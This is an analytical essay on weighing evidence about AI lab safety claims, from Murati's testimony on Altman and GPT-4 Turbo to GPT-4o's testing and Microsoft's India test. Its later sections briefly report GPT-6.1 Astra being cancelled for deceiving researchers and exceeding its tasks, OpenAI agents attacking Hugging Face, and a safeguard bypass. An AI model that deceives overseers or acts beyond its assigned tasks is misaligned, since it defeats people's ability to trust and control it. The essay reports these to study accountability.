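We can be fairly confident that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Peters referred only to a new GPT model, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* (2026) took the name from *The New Yorker*. But lawyers had already used that name when they questioned Sutskever and McCauley in 2025.

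Whether Altman lied is harder to establish. A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no. Peters wrote that Altman "lied to her", which adds a claim about what Altman believed. Murati knows firsthand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not what Kwon or any other lawyer had told Altman.

Eddy touched on this gap when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon was general counsel at the time. He didn't remember. If Kwon had already moved to another job, Altman could have spoken to a different lawyer without Kwon knowing. Eddy did not name such a lawyer, so this is only a possibility. Altman could also have misunderstood a real conversation with Kwon. If Altman spoke to no lawyer, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

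### How reliable is Murati?

Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she may gain if people distrust Altman. But her complaints began before she founded the company. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, described a September 2022 document in which Murati criticised Altman's management, apparently to him directly. She complained of "constant panic" and asked him to raise his concerns with her instead of letting her hear them from others.

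Murati's behaviour after the firing is more puzzling. She had supplied much of the material against Altman, yet within days she was the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had influenced the directors. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and feared the company would collapse.

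Field thought the documents mostly confused Murati's own story. They do make it hard to say what she wanted in November 2023, but that has little bearing on what Kwon told her earlier. Someone who wanted Altman to stay is also less likely to have invented an exchange to remove him. She might still have interpreted a real exchange in the worst way while she was angry with him.

Murati also described the problem more narrowly than many people who quote her. She called her criticism "completely management related". She complained that Altman told different people different things and made her job harder. The DSB exchange was an example. She did not testify that OpenAI had released a dangerous model.

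### What Altman and OpenAI answered

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers challenged Altman's credibility with testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. The three had some separate experiences that bear on Altman's general honesty, but Sutskever was repeating Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo exchange.

When Molo asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, Altman replied "I believe so", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, but it doesn't include his version of the conversation with Murati or the name of a lawyer who had given him the advice. IBTimes UK noted that Altman disputed or did not recall several events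 in the *New Yorker* article, but didn't say whether the conversation was one of them.

OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes and an attempt to help Musk's own AI company, xAI. Its lawyer's questions to Sutskever were more useful because they exposed a real weakness in the memo. They showed that Sutskever never called Kwon, which is a good reason not to rely on him as a witness to this exchange. But they did not undermine the firsthand account of Murati, who did speak to Kwon.

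### Toner's request for documents in 2022

People often mention this claim together with another story about Altman and the DSB. In late 2022, many months before the GPT-4 Turbo exchange, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that one of the three had been approved. Ronan Farrow, quoted by IBTimes UK, says the most controversial features had not been approved. Both accounts can be true if the approved enhancement was the least controversial.

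| | GPT-4 enhancements | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| When | Late 2022 | 2023 |
| Whom Altman told | The directors | Murati |
| What he allegedly said | The DSB had approved three enhancements | The lawyers had decided that DSB review was unnecessary |
| Who checked | Toner, by asking for documents | Murati, by asking Kwon |
| Root source | Toner and the approval records | Murati, and Kwon's messages if the screenshots include them |

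Toner's account doesn't depend on Murati or Sutskever, because the directors heard Altman's statement themselves. McCauley also confirmed in her deposition that it was a factor in the firing. The account therefore independently supports the broader complaint that Altman gave people wrong information about safety reviews. It only weakly supports the GPT-4 Turbo claim, because Altman being wrong about approvals in 2022 doesn't mean he was wrong about legal advice in 2023.

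If the DSB did not reliably write down its approvals, the missing approvals do not show that it never approved the enhancements. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026), a running account of the trial, Toner said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If its early methods were loose, a member might have approved something in conversation and left no record, or Altman might have mistaken a favourable discussion for a decision. The people who sat on the DSB in 2022 could say whether either happened.

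### What the oath and the questioning added

A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important to the case can be prosecuted for perjury, so a deliberate lie is riskier there than in an interview. An oath therefore mainly strengthens what Schum called veracity. It can't correct an honest mistake or turn secondhand knowledge into firsthand knowledge. Sutskever could have sincerely sworn in 2023 that Altman had lied about Kwon's opinion.

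Cross-examination is better at finding that kind of problem, because the other side's lawyer has every reason to ask how the witness knows. Directors had acted on the memo in 2023, and reporters were still drawing on it in 2026. Eddy established with a few questions that its author had not called Kwon, Lightcap or Diane Yoon, whom he had named as present at meetings between Murati and Altman.

The lawyers also shape the answers. One of them read McCauley a list of incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the firing. The lawyer introduced the word "misrepresentation" in the item about GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley agreed, then added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". Her addition is more informative than her yes because it was unprompted and shows how she knew.

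Murati's questioners got a similar result when they asked whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023. She answered "not always". A reporter quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) said she paused for a very long time first. Her answer is much milder than "a consistent pattern of lying", though she also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. Jurors watched a recording of her testimony, so lawyers could not ask her about what other witnesses said at the trial.

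Sworn testimony can also test earlier journalism. Eddy read Sutskever two statements about him from Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article. Sutskever, who had not spoken to Hagey for the article, confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's membership to change so that it could replace Altman. But he denied expecting employees to cheer the firing, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Hagey's sources seem to have known his plans better than his expectations, unless his memory had changed by 2025.

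The case produced stronger evidence for another old claim, that Altman failed to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release. McCauley confirmed it in her deposition. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she is not a neutral witness. But both women could know firsthand whether Altman had told them, whereas neither Sutskever nor McCauley had firsthand knowledge of Altman's conversation with Murati.

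### Why the verdict doesn't decide who was right

During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors instead decided the case on a filing deadline, finding that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury was only advisory, but that the judge adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims.

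A court can dismiss a case as late without deciding whether its accusations are true. The jurors could have reached the same verdict whether or not they believed Murati's testimony. OpenAI's win therefore neither confirms nor refutes her claim that Altman misled her.

Even a verdict for Musk might not have settled what Kwon had said about the model. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and jurors could have decided either accusation without resolving that question. The DSB exchange mattered mainly as evidence of Altman's character. The law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI did not publicly settle what Kwon had said either.

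Kwon could add the most now by saying under oath what he told Altman and whether another lawyer might have advised Altman. Altman's messages to the legal team from those weeks would provide a check on both men's memories. The DSB's file on GPT-4 Turbo would show when the review took place and what the reviewers decided, but probably not why Altman thought, or said he thought, that the model didn't need a review.

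## What can release dates and published documents confirm?

The records that would settle the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo are private, but outsiders can test some insider claims against public documents. They work out which dates a claim implies, build a timeline from the company's launch posts, system cards and safety frameworks, and look for conflicts between the two.

### Turning a claim into dates

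Dana said her team had the final model for four days. If the company had announced that it finished the model two days before launch, she would be wrong. If it had finished six weeks before, she could still be right, because it might not have given her team the model until the last week. Companies publish the launch date, when pre-release testing had to end, but seldom the date testers received the model. A public timeline can usually set, at most, an upper limit on how long the tests took.

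A release date that matches an insider's claim is evidence for it only if a false claim could have failed to match. Anyone inventing a story about a rushed May launch would look up the launch date first, so the model's release in May has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A document that the company publishes after the insider has spoken is a better test, because the insider probably couldn't have shaped the story to fit it.

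To test a claim that a company broke a promise, an investigator has to read the framework that was in force when the model came out. Companies revise these documents, so a launch that would break the 2025 version may have complied with the 2023 one. The investigator also has to check whether the promise had a deadline. If the company said only that a report was "forthcoming," even a long delay doesn't mean it missed a deadline.

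A timeline can show the order of events and whether a promised document is missing. It can't show whether the tests were good, since a team may learn more from four days with the right version of a model than from two months with the wrong one. It also leaves out events that nobody announced, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, in an article reprinted by the *Sun Journal*, that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o, its new flagship model, into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

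The procedure came from the first version of the Preparedness Framework, which the AI policy database AGORA dates to December 18, 2023, in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the framework's main promises in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would evaluate all its frontier models, including each time the effective computing power used in training doubled, and would keep "scorecards" of their risks up to date. The framework set no minimum number of days for testing, so a week of testing did not in itself break it.

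OpenAI announced the model in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) and described its tests at length in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) helps date the *Post* report.

| Date | Event | Distance from launch |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI adopts the framework | 147 days before |
| Early March 2024 | Outside testers start work on early versions of the model | About 10 weeks before |
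| April | The preparedness team and company leaders agree on a fallback plan | 2 to 6 weeks before |
| May 8 | Date printed on the model's risk scorecard | 5 days before |
| May 13 | Launch, without the new voice features | – |
| July 12 | Other outlets cover the *Post* report | 60 days after |
| July 24 to 26 | The scorecard appears on the launch page | 72 to 74 days after |
| August 8 | OpenAI publishes the system card | 87 days after |

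None of these dates conflicts with the *Post* report, but most of them could hardly have done so. The launch date had already been public for two months when the article appeared. The system card is more useful because it came out four weeks after the article. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had run the framework's evaluations throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch". That sweep could well have taken a week, but OpenAI gave no dates for it.

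The best evidence that the evaluations took a single week is still one person's account. A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, told the *Post* that a week had been enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been "squeezed". The representative had helped to plan the tests and was defending them, so the admission was informed and there was little reason to make it up. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Both sides could therefore agree that the evaluations took a week and still disagree about whether that was long enough.

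The evidence supports the claim that the final round of framework tests before GPT-4o's launch took a week, but OpenAI's testing of the model as a whole took longer. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions between early March and late June. The system card also describes a study of the model's persuasiveness in which researchers questioned participants again a week after the experiment, so that study alone took more than seven days. Much of this work concerned voice features that OpenAI had not yet released.

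An investigator can't check the detail about the party against any published date, and would need the invitation and the date testing began. The representative said that he and company leaders had agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. With that plan in place, the company could expect to launch something in May whatever the tests found, so the invitation is weak evidence that leaders had decided to ignore the results.

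The hurried week of testing probably didn't let a dangerous model through. GPT-4o solved 19 percent of the hacking challenges set at high-school level and none at college level, and it failed all 100 trials of tasks that involved copying itself and acquiring resources. After the launch, METR, an independent evaluator, ran 86 tasks and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured. Employees had also expected the model to pass. But a hasty test will usually pass a safe model, so the result can't show that the same week would have caught a dangerous one. The representative said the team had told itself "Let's not do it again" about the schedule.

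Held said that OpenAI had tested the model extensively to comply with its commitments to the White House, which were voluntary. The Decoder's retelling of the report, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, mistakenly calls these commitments "regulatory obligations". This small error could lead a reader checking for broken promises to look for a regulation that OpenAI had violated.

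### A scorecard dated May 8

The GPT-4o scorecard shows why investigators need archived copies as well as live pages. On launch day, OpenAI wrote that the model did not score above "medium" risk in any of four categories, but it did not give the rating for each category that the framework had promised. The launch page now has a scorecard with all four ratings, under the words "Updated May 8, 2024", so someone reading it today would naturally assume that the ratings were public when the model came out.

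Archived copies of the page from May 13 and July 24 contain no scorecard. A copy from July 26 has one labelled May 8, but it gives only an overall rating of medium. The separate ratings (medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons such as biological ones) were added later.

The label may correctly give the date when OpenAI settled the ratings internally, which would fit a week of testing that ended shortly before the launch. But it isn't the scorecard's publication date, which the page doesn't give. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release, just as we've done for GPT‑4o". For GPT-4o, OpenAI published one sentence of findings on the day of the release and the full results 87 days later.

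Archived copies can only show that an edit was made between two dates, not who made it or why. Some services now track changes to company documents automatically, which saves work but adds another source to check. ConductAtlas, one such tracker, reports that OpenAI assessed GPT-4o as a medium risk for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and presents a sentence to that effect as the document's original text. But the system card rates the model low on cybersecurity and on biological threats. The model's overall rating was medium because of persuasion, and the tracker may have attached that rating to the wrong categories.

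### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The three accounts cited here all come from that report. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributed it to eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said that testing for GPT-4 had been allowed six months, and quoted a current tester who called the change "reckless".

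Release dates are little help in measuring the change, because an outsider would need two dates for each model and OpenAI publishes only the release date. Models released close together don't prove that each one had a short test, because a company can test several at once. The comparison may also be uneven, since "six months" could cover all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 before its launch, while "days" could be the time that one outside group had with one version of a later model.

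OpenAI's own writing supports part of the report. Four days after the article, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a spokesperson later pointed to it when a reporter asked about the article. OpenAI wrote there that it could now deploy better models "more often than ever" and needed evaluations suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". This confirms that releases were speeding up and that OpenAI was changing its tests to keep pace, but not that the tests had become less thorough. Automated tests may cover in two days what people once did in two months. OpenAI also promised periodic "deeper dives" to check the faster tests.

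Later system cards show that the duration of testing reveals little by itself. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking part of the safeguards for a new coding model. The card discloses that they used earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access to the new model, needed only about ten hours of manual work to develop a general method of bypassing the safeguards.

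### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which a company statement and release dates both matched a press report. In September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model, which was due in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and gone beyond the tasks they gave it. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model did not come out in October. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026).

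The reported cancellation could be checked, because a launch in October would have refuted it. But the lack of a launch doesn't confirm the reason, since a model that was too expensive to run wouldn't have launched either. The safety explanation depends on OpenAI's account and on what sources told the *Journal*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a similar account from *The New York Times*, but both newspapers may have spoken to the same executives.

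OpenAI had an interest in looking careful that month, after two halts to its training. But a company that only wanted to look careful would probably not publicise that its model deceived its own researchers. The cancellation also had a cost, though Gangwar's list of releases suggests it was smaller than it might have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, so customers already had something new to buy.

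The version numbers don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 or a different model. They also don't show whether it had to meet the same standard as GPT-6.1, but results for both models on the same tests would.

### Scoring 16 companies on their promises

Following one model at a time shows little about how companies compare. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments the White House had secured from them, mostly in 2023. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and reporting on their risks.

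The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each company and indicator, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The disagreements came partly from vague promises, such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

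OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13. The average was 53 percent.

These scores measure what companies have publicly documented. A zero means the researchers found insufficient evidence from the company, which may have kept the promise without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the *Post* article on GPT-4o could not have lowered OpenAI's score, even if it was accurate. OpenAI got full credit for the range of risks its testing covered, but the method did not measure whether the testers had enough time.

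Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made audio and images, largely because those that don't make such models passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

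The study has an error of its own, which a reader can find by arithmetic. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting models from theft as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points between them. Eleven companies earned none, and none of the other five earned all three, so the total was at most 10 points, or 21 percent. This rules out 22.9 percent. The study reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, so 17 percent fits if Amazon and Google earned one each.

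### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's framework?

A more precise way to use public documents is to compare a single release with a single rule. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the framework. OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but was treating it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

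Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had also helped compile the OpenAI Files, alleged that the release broke the framework. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53 had taken effect in January. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

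The dispute is over one table in the 2025 framework. The table lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model with High cybersecurity ability, including protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". The list adds no further condition to this requirement. But the neighbouring risk column mentions a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

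OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the second. In the system card, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Calvin's reading is more natural, since the list of safeguards contains no exception. But OpenAI's reading is not absurd, because the list's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and misalignment protections would address the risk that involves autonomy.

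Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence works only if the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. It also wrote there that the model's success in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks, and improved autonomy may still fall short of what the framework describes. Still, OpenAI assumed the model had the dangerous level of cybersecurity ability because it couldn't rule that out, and it did not make the same assumption about autonomy.

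The documents settle two smaller points. The note came out on the same day as the model, whereas The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of the model's internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards against these risks. The remaining disagreement is whether the framework required more.

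There had been no public ruling when Nolan wrote the article, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *Fortune* changed the headline the day the article was published to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and disclosed the change in a note at the end. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4o has no similar note about its scorecard.

The same critics returned to the framework in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached Critical, the framework's highest level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This time OpenAI had disclosed the attack, so the dispute was over whether the models met the definition of Critical. One way a model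 can meet it is by devising and carrying out "novel" attacks on "hardened" targets when given only a broad goal. A public timeline can establish when the attack took place and when training stopped and resumed, but engineers with access to the logs would have to judge whether the attack was novel and the target hardened.

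## What does a company's denial, confirmation or silence show?

OpenAI's engineers have the logs that could show whether the Hugging Face attack was novel, so anyone else has to ask the company. Right of reply is the practice of asking the subject of an allegation to respond before publication, and reporting the answer. It lets the company correct a mistake and gives readers some evidence, because a company that knows an allegation is false can often answer it in ways that would be risky if the allegation were true.

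Reporters get useful answers by asking precise questions. If Dana's reporter asks whether the company rushed its safety tests, the company can reply that it takes safety seriously. If the reporter asks on what date Dana's team received the final model, the same reply would look evasive. The company also needs time to check its records. If the question arrives an hour before the deadline, even an honest spokesperson may only be able to offer a general assurance.

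Spokespeople usually get their information secondhand, so a denial is only as reliable as the information of whoever briefed them. One newspaper attributed OpenAI's statement that it "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o to Lindsey Held, while Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) attributed it to Liz Bourgeois, which suggests that the company had prepared the statement.

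### Six kinds of answer

A specific denial commits the company to details that a record could contradict. If Dana's company says her team received the final model 16 days before launch, one forwarded email could prove it wrong. A company that knows the insider's claim is true will usually avoid that risk.

Companies sometimes deny allegations that nobody made. "We have never released a model without testing it" sounds like a rebuttal of Dana's claim, but she said that her team had four days, so both statements can be true. A reader can spot this by writing the allegation and the reply side by side and asking whether the reply would be false if the allegation were true.

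A company may also confirm a fact but dispute what it means. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that the superalignment team disbanded after Jan Leike left OpenAI, and that OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company. It was then clear that the team no longer existed, but not whether its work continued.

A general assurance commits a company to almost nothing. OpenAI's leaders answered Leike's criticism by saying it was fine if meeting their safety standard delayed releases. That doesn't show whether his team had been short of computing power.

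A company that says "no comment" commits itself to nothing. A company may also reverse an earlier answer, which affects both the credibility of the original claim and how far readers should trust the company's next denial.

Likelihood ratios can show roughly how much each answer should matter. Suppose a reader thinks Dana has an even chance of being right about the four days and expects the company to give one of five answers. The probabilities below are invented.

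| The company's answer | Chance of this answer if Dana is right | Chance if she is wrong | Probability that she is right, given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific denial | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Denial of something she didn't allege | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Confirmation with a different reading | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| General assurance | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| No comment | 25% | 24% | 51% |

If a specific denial counts against Dana, the lack of one must count at least slightly in her favour. In this example, a reader who learns only that the company didn't give a specific denial should raise the probability that Dana is right from 50 to 61 percent. The increase would be smaller for a company that rarely discusses details, because it probably wouldn't have given a specific denial even if Dana were wrong.

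If the company had once firmly denied something that turned out to be true, its later denials would be weaker evidence. A reader might raise the chance of a false denial from 5 to 15 percent, and a specific denial would then leave the probability that Dana is right at 27 percent instead of 11. A correction the next day that explained who had made the mistake would weaken later denials less than one that came only after somebody else had produced proof.

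### Why an honest company may say nothing

An employer that explains a dismissal may expose private facts about the person and their colleagues. If it alleges misconduct that it can't prove, the former employee may sue for defamation. During a lawsuit, lawyers tend to advise silence because the other side can use anything executives say and because a judge may have sealed some of the documents. After a cyberattack, a company that describes a weakness before fixing it helps the next attacker.

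These reasons justify some silences better than others. A company can keep a software flaw secret and still say when it discovered the attack. An employee can let the company discuss their own record, but not a colleague's private emails. When the reason doesn't fit the question, silence is slightly more suspicious. A company can reduce the suspicion by explaining what prevents it from answering and when that will change.

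OpenAI's silence about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, is a typical case. Aschenbrenner told his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, saying among other things that he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week and warned readers that they had heard only one side. The silence adds little support to Aschenbrenner's account, because a cautious employer might have said nothing whether or not he was right.

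### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft gave several kinds of answer to one set of questions about its Bing search engine. It had allegedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 before getting approval from the DSB, its joint safety board with OpenAI. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

Users in India had complained about a Microsoft chatbot. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that a bot named Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Another user, quoted by Semafor, wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

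The complaints attracted attention only in February 2023, after Microsoft launched a new Bing with a chatbot that declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist and said its name was Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Ben Schmidt, an executive at an information-mapping company, spotted the old forum post. The AI researcher Gary Marcus at first suspected a hoax, then decided it wasn't one.

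*Fortune* couldn't independently confirm that the bot had written the replies Gupta posted. But the replies are probably genuine, because a hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to guess both the bot's name and the hostile manner that made it notorious three months later. The post was also on Microsoft's website, where a user could not easily have faked the date.

The post is good evidence that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot in India. It is weaker evidence that the model was GPT-4, since an older model with similar instructions might have behaved the same way. It provides no information about the DSB.

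| When | Microsoft's answer | Did it rule out a test of GPT-4 in India in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Mikhail Parakhin, an executive: Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type" | No, it concerned complaints |
| February 2023 | Caitlin Roulston, a spokesperson: Sydney was the old codename of a chatbot that used "earlier models", and Microsoft had been testing it in India since late 2020 | No, it left open which models Microsoft used later |
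| October 2023 | A policy document: the DSB had reviewed several models, including GPT-4 | No, it gave no date for the review |
| Later, to *The New York Times* | Frank Shaw, a spokesperson: the India tests did not involve GPT-4 | Yes |
| After Shaw's denial | Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India | No, it confirmed the test |

Parakhin's statement was the easiest to check, and the forum posts contradicted it. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. He may well have been sincere. People who say there were no complaints usually mean that none reached them, and the representative's confusion suggests that nobody had forwarded these complaints to his team.

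Roulston made the statement in answer to The Verge's questions about Sydney, before anyone had publicly asked about GPT-4. Microsoft could not have started with GPT-4 in 2020, because the model didn't exist, but it could have switched models during the test. Roulston didn't specify which model Gupta was using two years later. Once the allegation about GPT-4 appeared, someone who remembered the phrase "earlier models" could easily have taken the statement as a denial. When *Fortune* asked about Gupta's exchange, Microsoft didn't comment on it and pointed to a blog post about the new Bing.

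Microsoft (2023) submitted the policy document to the UK government before its AI safety summit. The company wrote that it and OpenAI had established the DSB's processes in 2021, so it couldn't argue that the processes didn't exist when the test took place. It also wrote that some models required review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft's statement that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 would be true even if the review came after the test in India. The company might also argue that a limited test was not a release, though "downstream deployment" seems broad enough to include a model that answers real users.

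Of these answers, only Shaw's denial directly contradicted the central allegation. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. A reader who had applied the invented numbers above to Shaw's denial would have become much less confident in an allegation that turned out to be true. That would have been reasonable at the time, because specific denials are usually the most reliable kind, but it shows why a denial shouldn't lower a probability to zero. Nothing public shows whether Shaw knew the truth or relied on a bad briefing.

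Secondary accounts differ on when Microsoft changed its answer. Madhyamam dates the confirmation to after *The New Yorker* published its investigation of Altman in April 2026. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) described an August 2024 letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had already raised the allegation about the test. Their sources included a *New York Times* report on OpenAI insiders from June 4, 2024, and Shaw's denial probably dates from that report.

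The denial may have been a press office's mistake if Microsoft corrected it within days. If the correction took until April 2026, the false denial stood for 22 months, and Microsoft's other answers about the DSB deserve much less trust. Dated copies of the *Times* article, including any correction at the end, would show which happened. Without them, it is much more certain that Microsoft gave the confirmation than when it did.

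Microsoft's confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, covers only the model. The claim that the DSB had not approved the test still depends on insiders and the records they have seen. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody had told its leadership. Both can be true only if the advice came from lower down in the company, or if "leadership" means the directors. The DSB's minutes could show whether it approved the test, and OpenAI's messages to Microsoft could show who gave the advice.

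### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

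Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers or that their work had been valuable. The researchers asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company and to preserve its ability to monitor its models, partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI said publicly that it supported both requests. The two sides disagree about what the researchers did and whether that was the real reason for their dismissal.

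OpenAI's explanation changed in emphasis over nine days. It first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On October 9, OpenAI said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI didn't directly answer when asked which policies they had broken.

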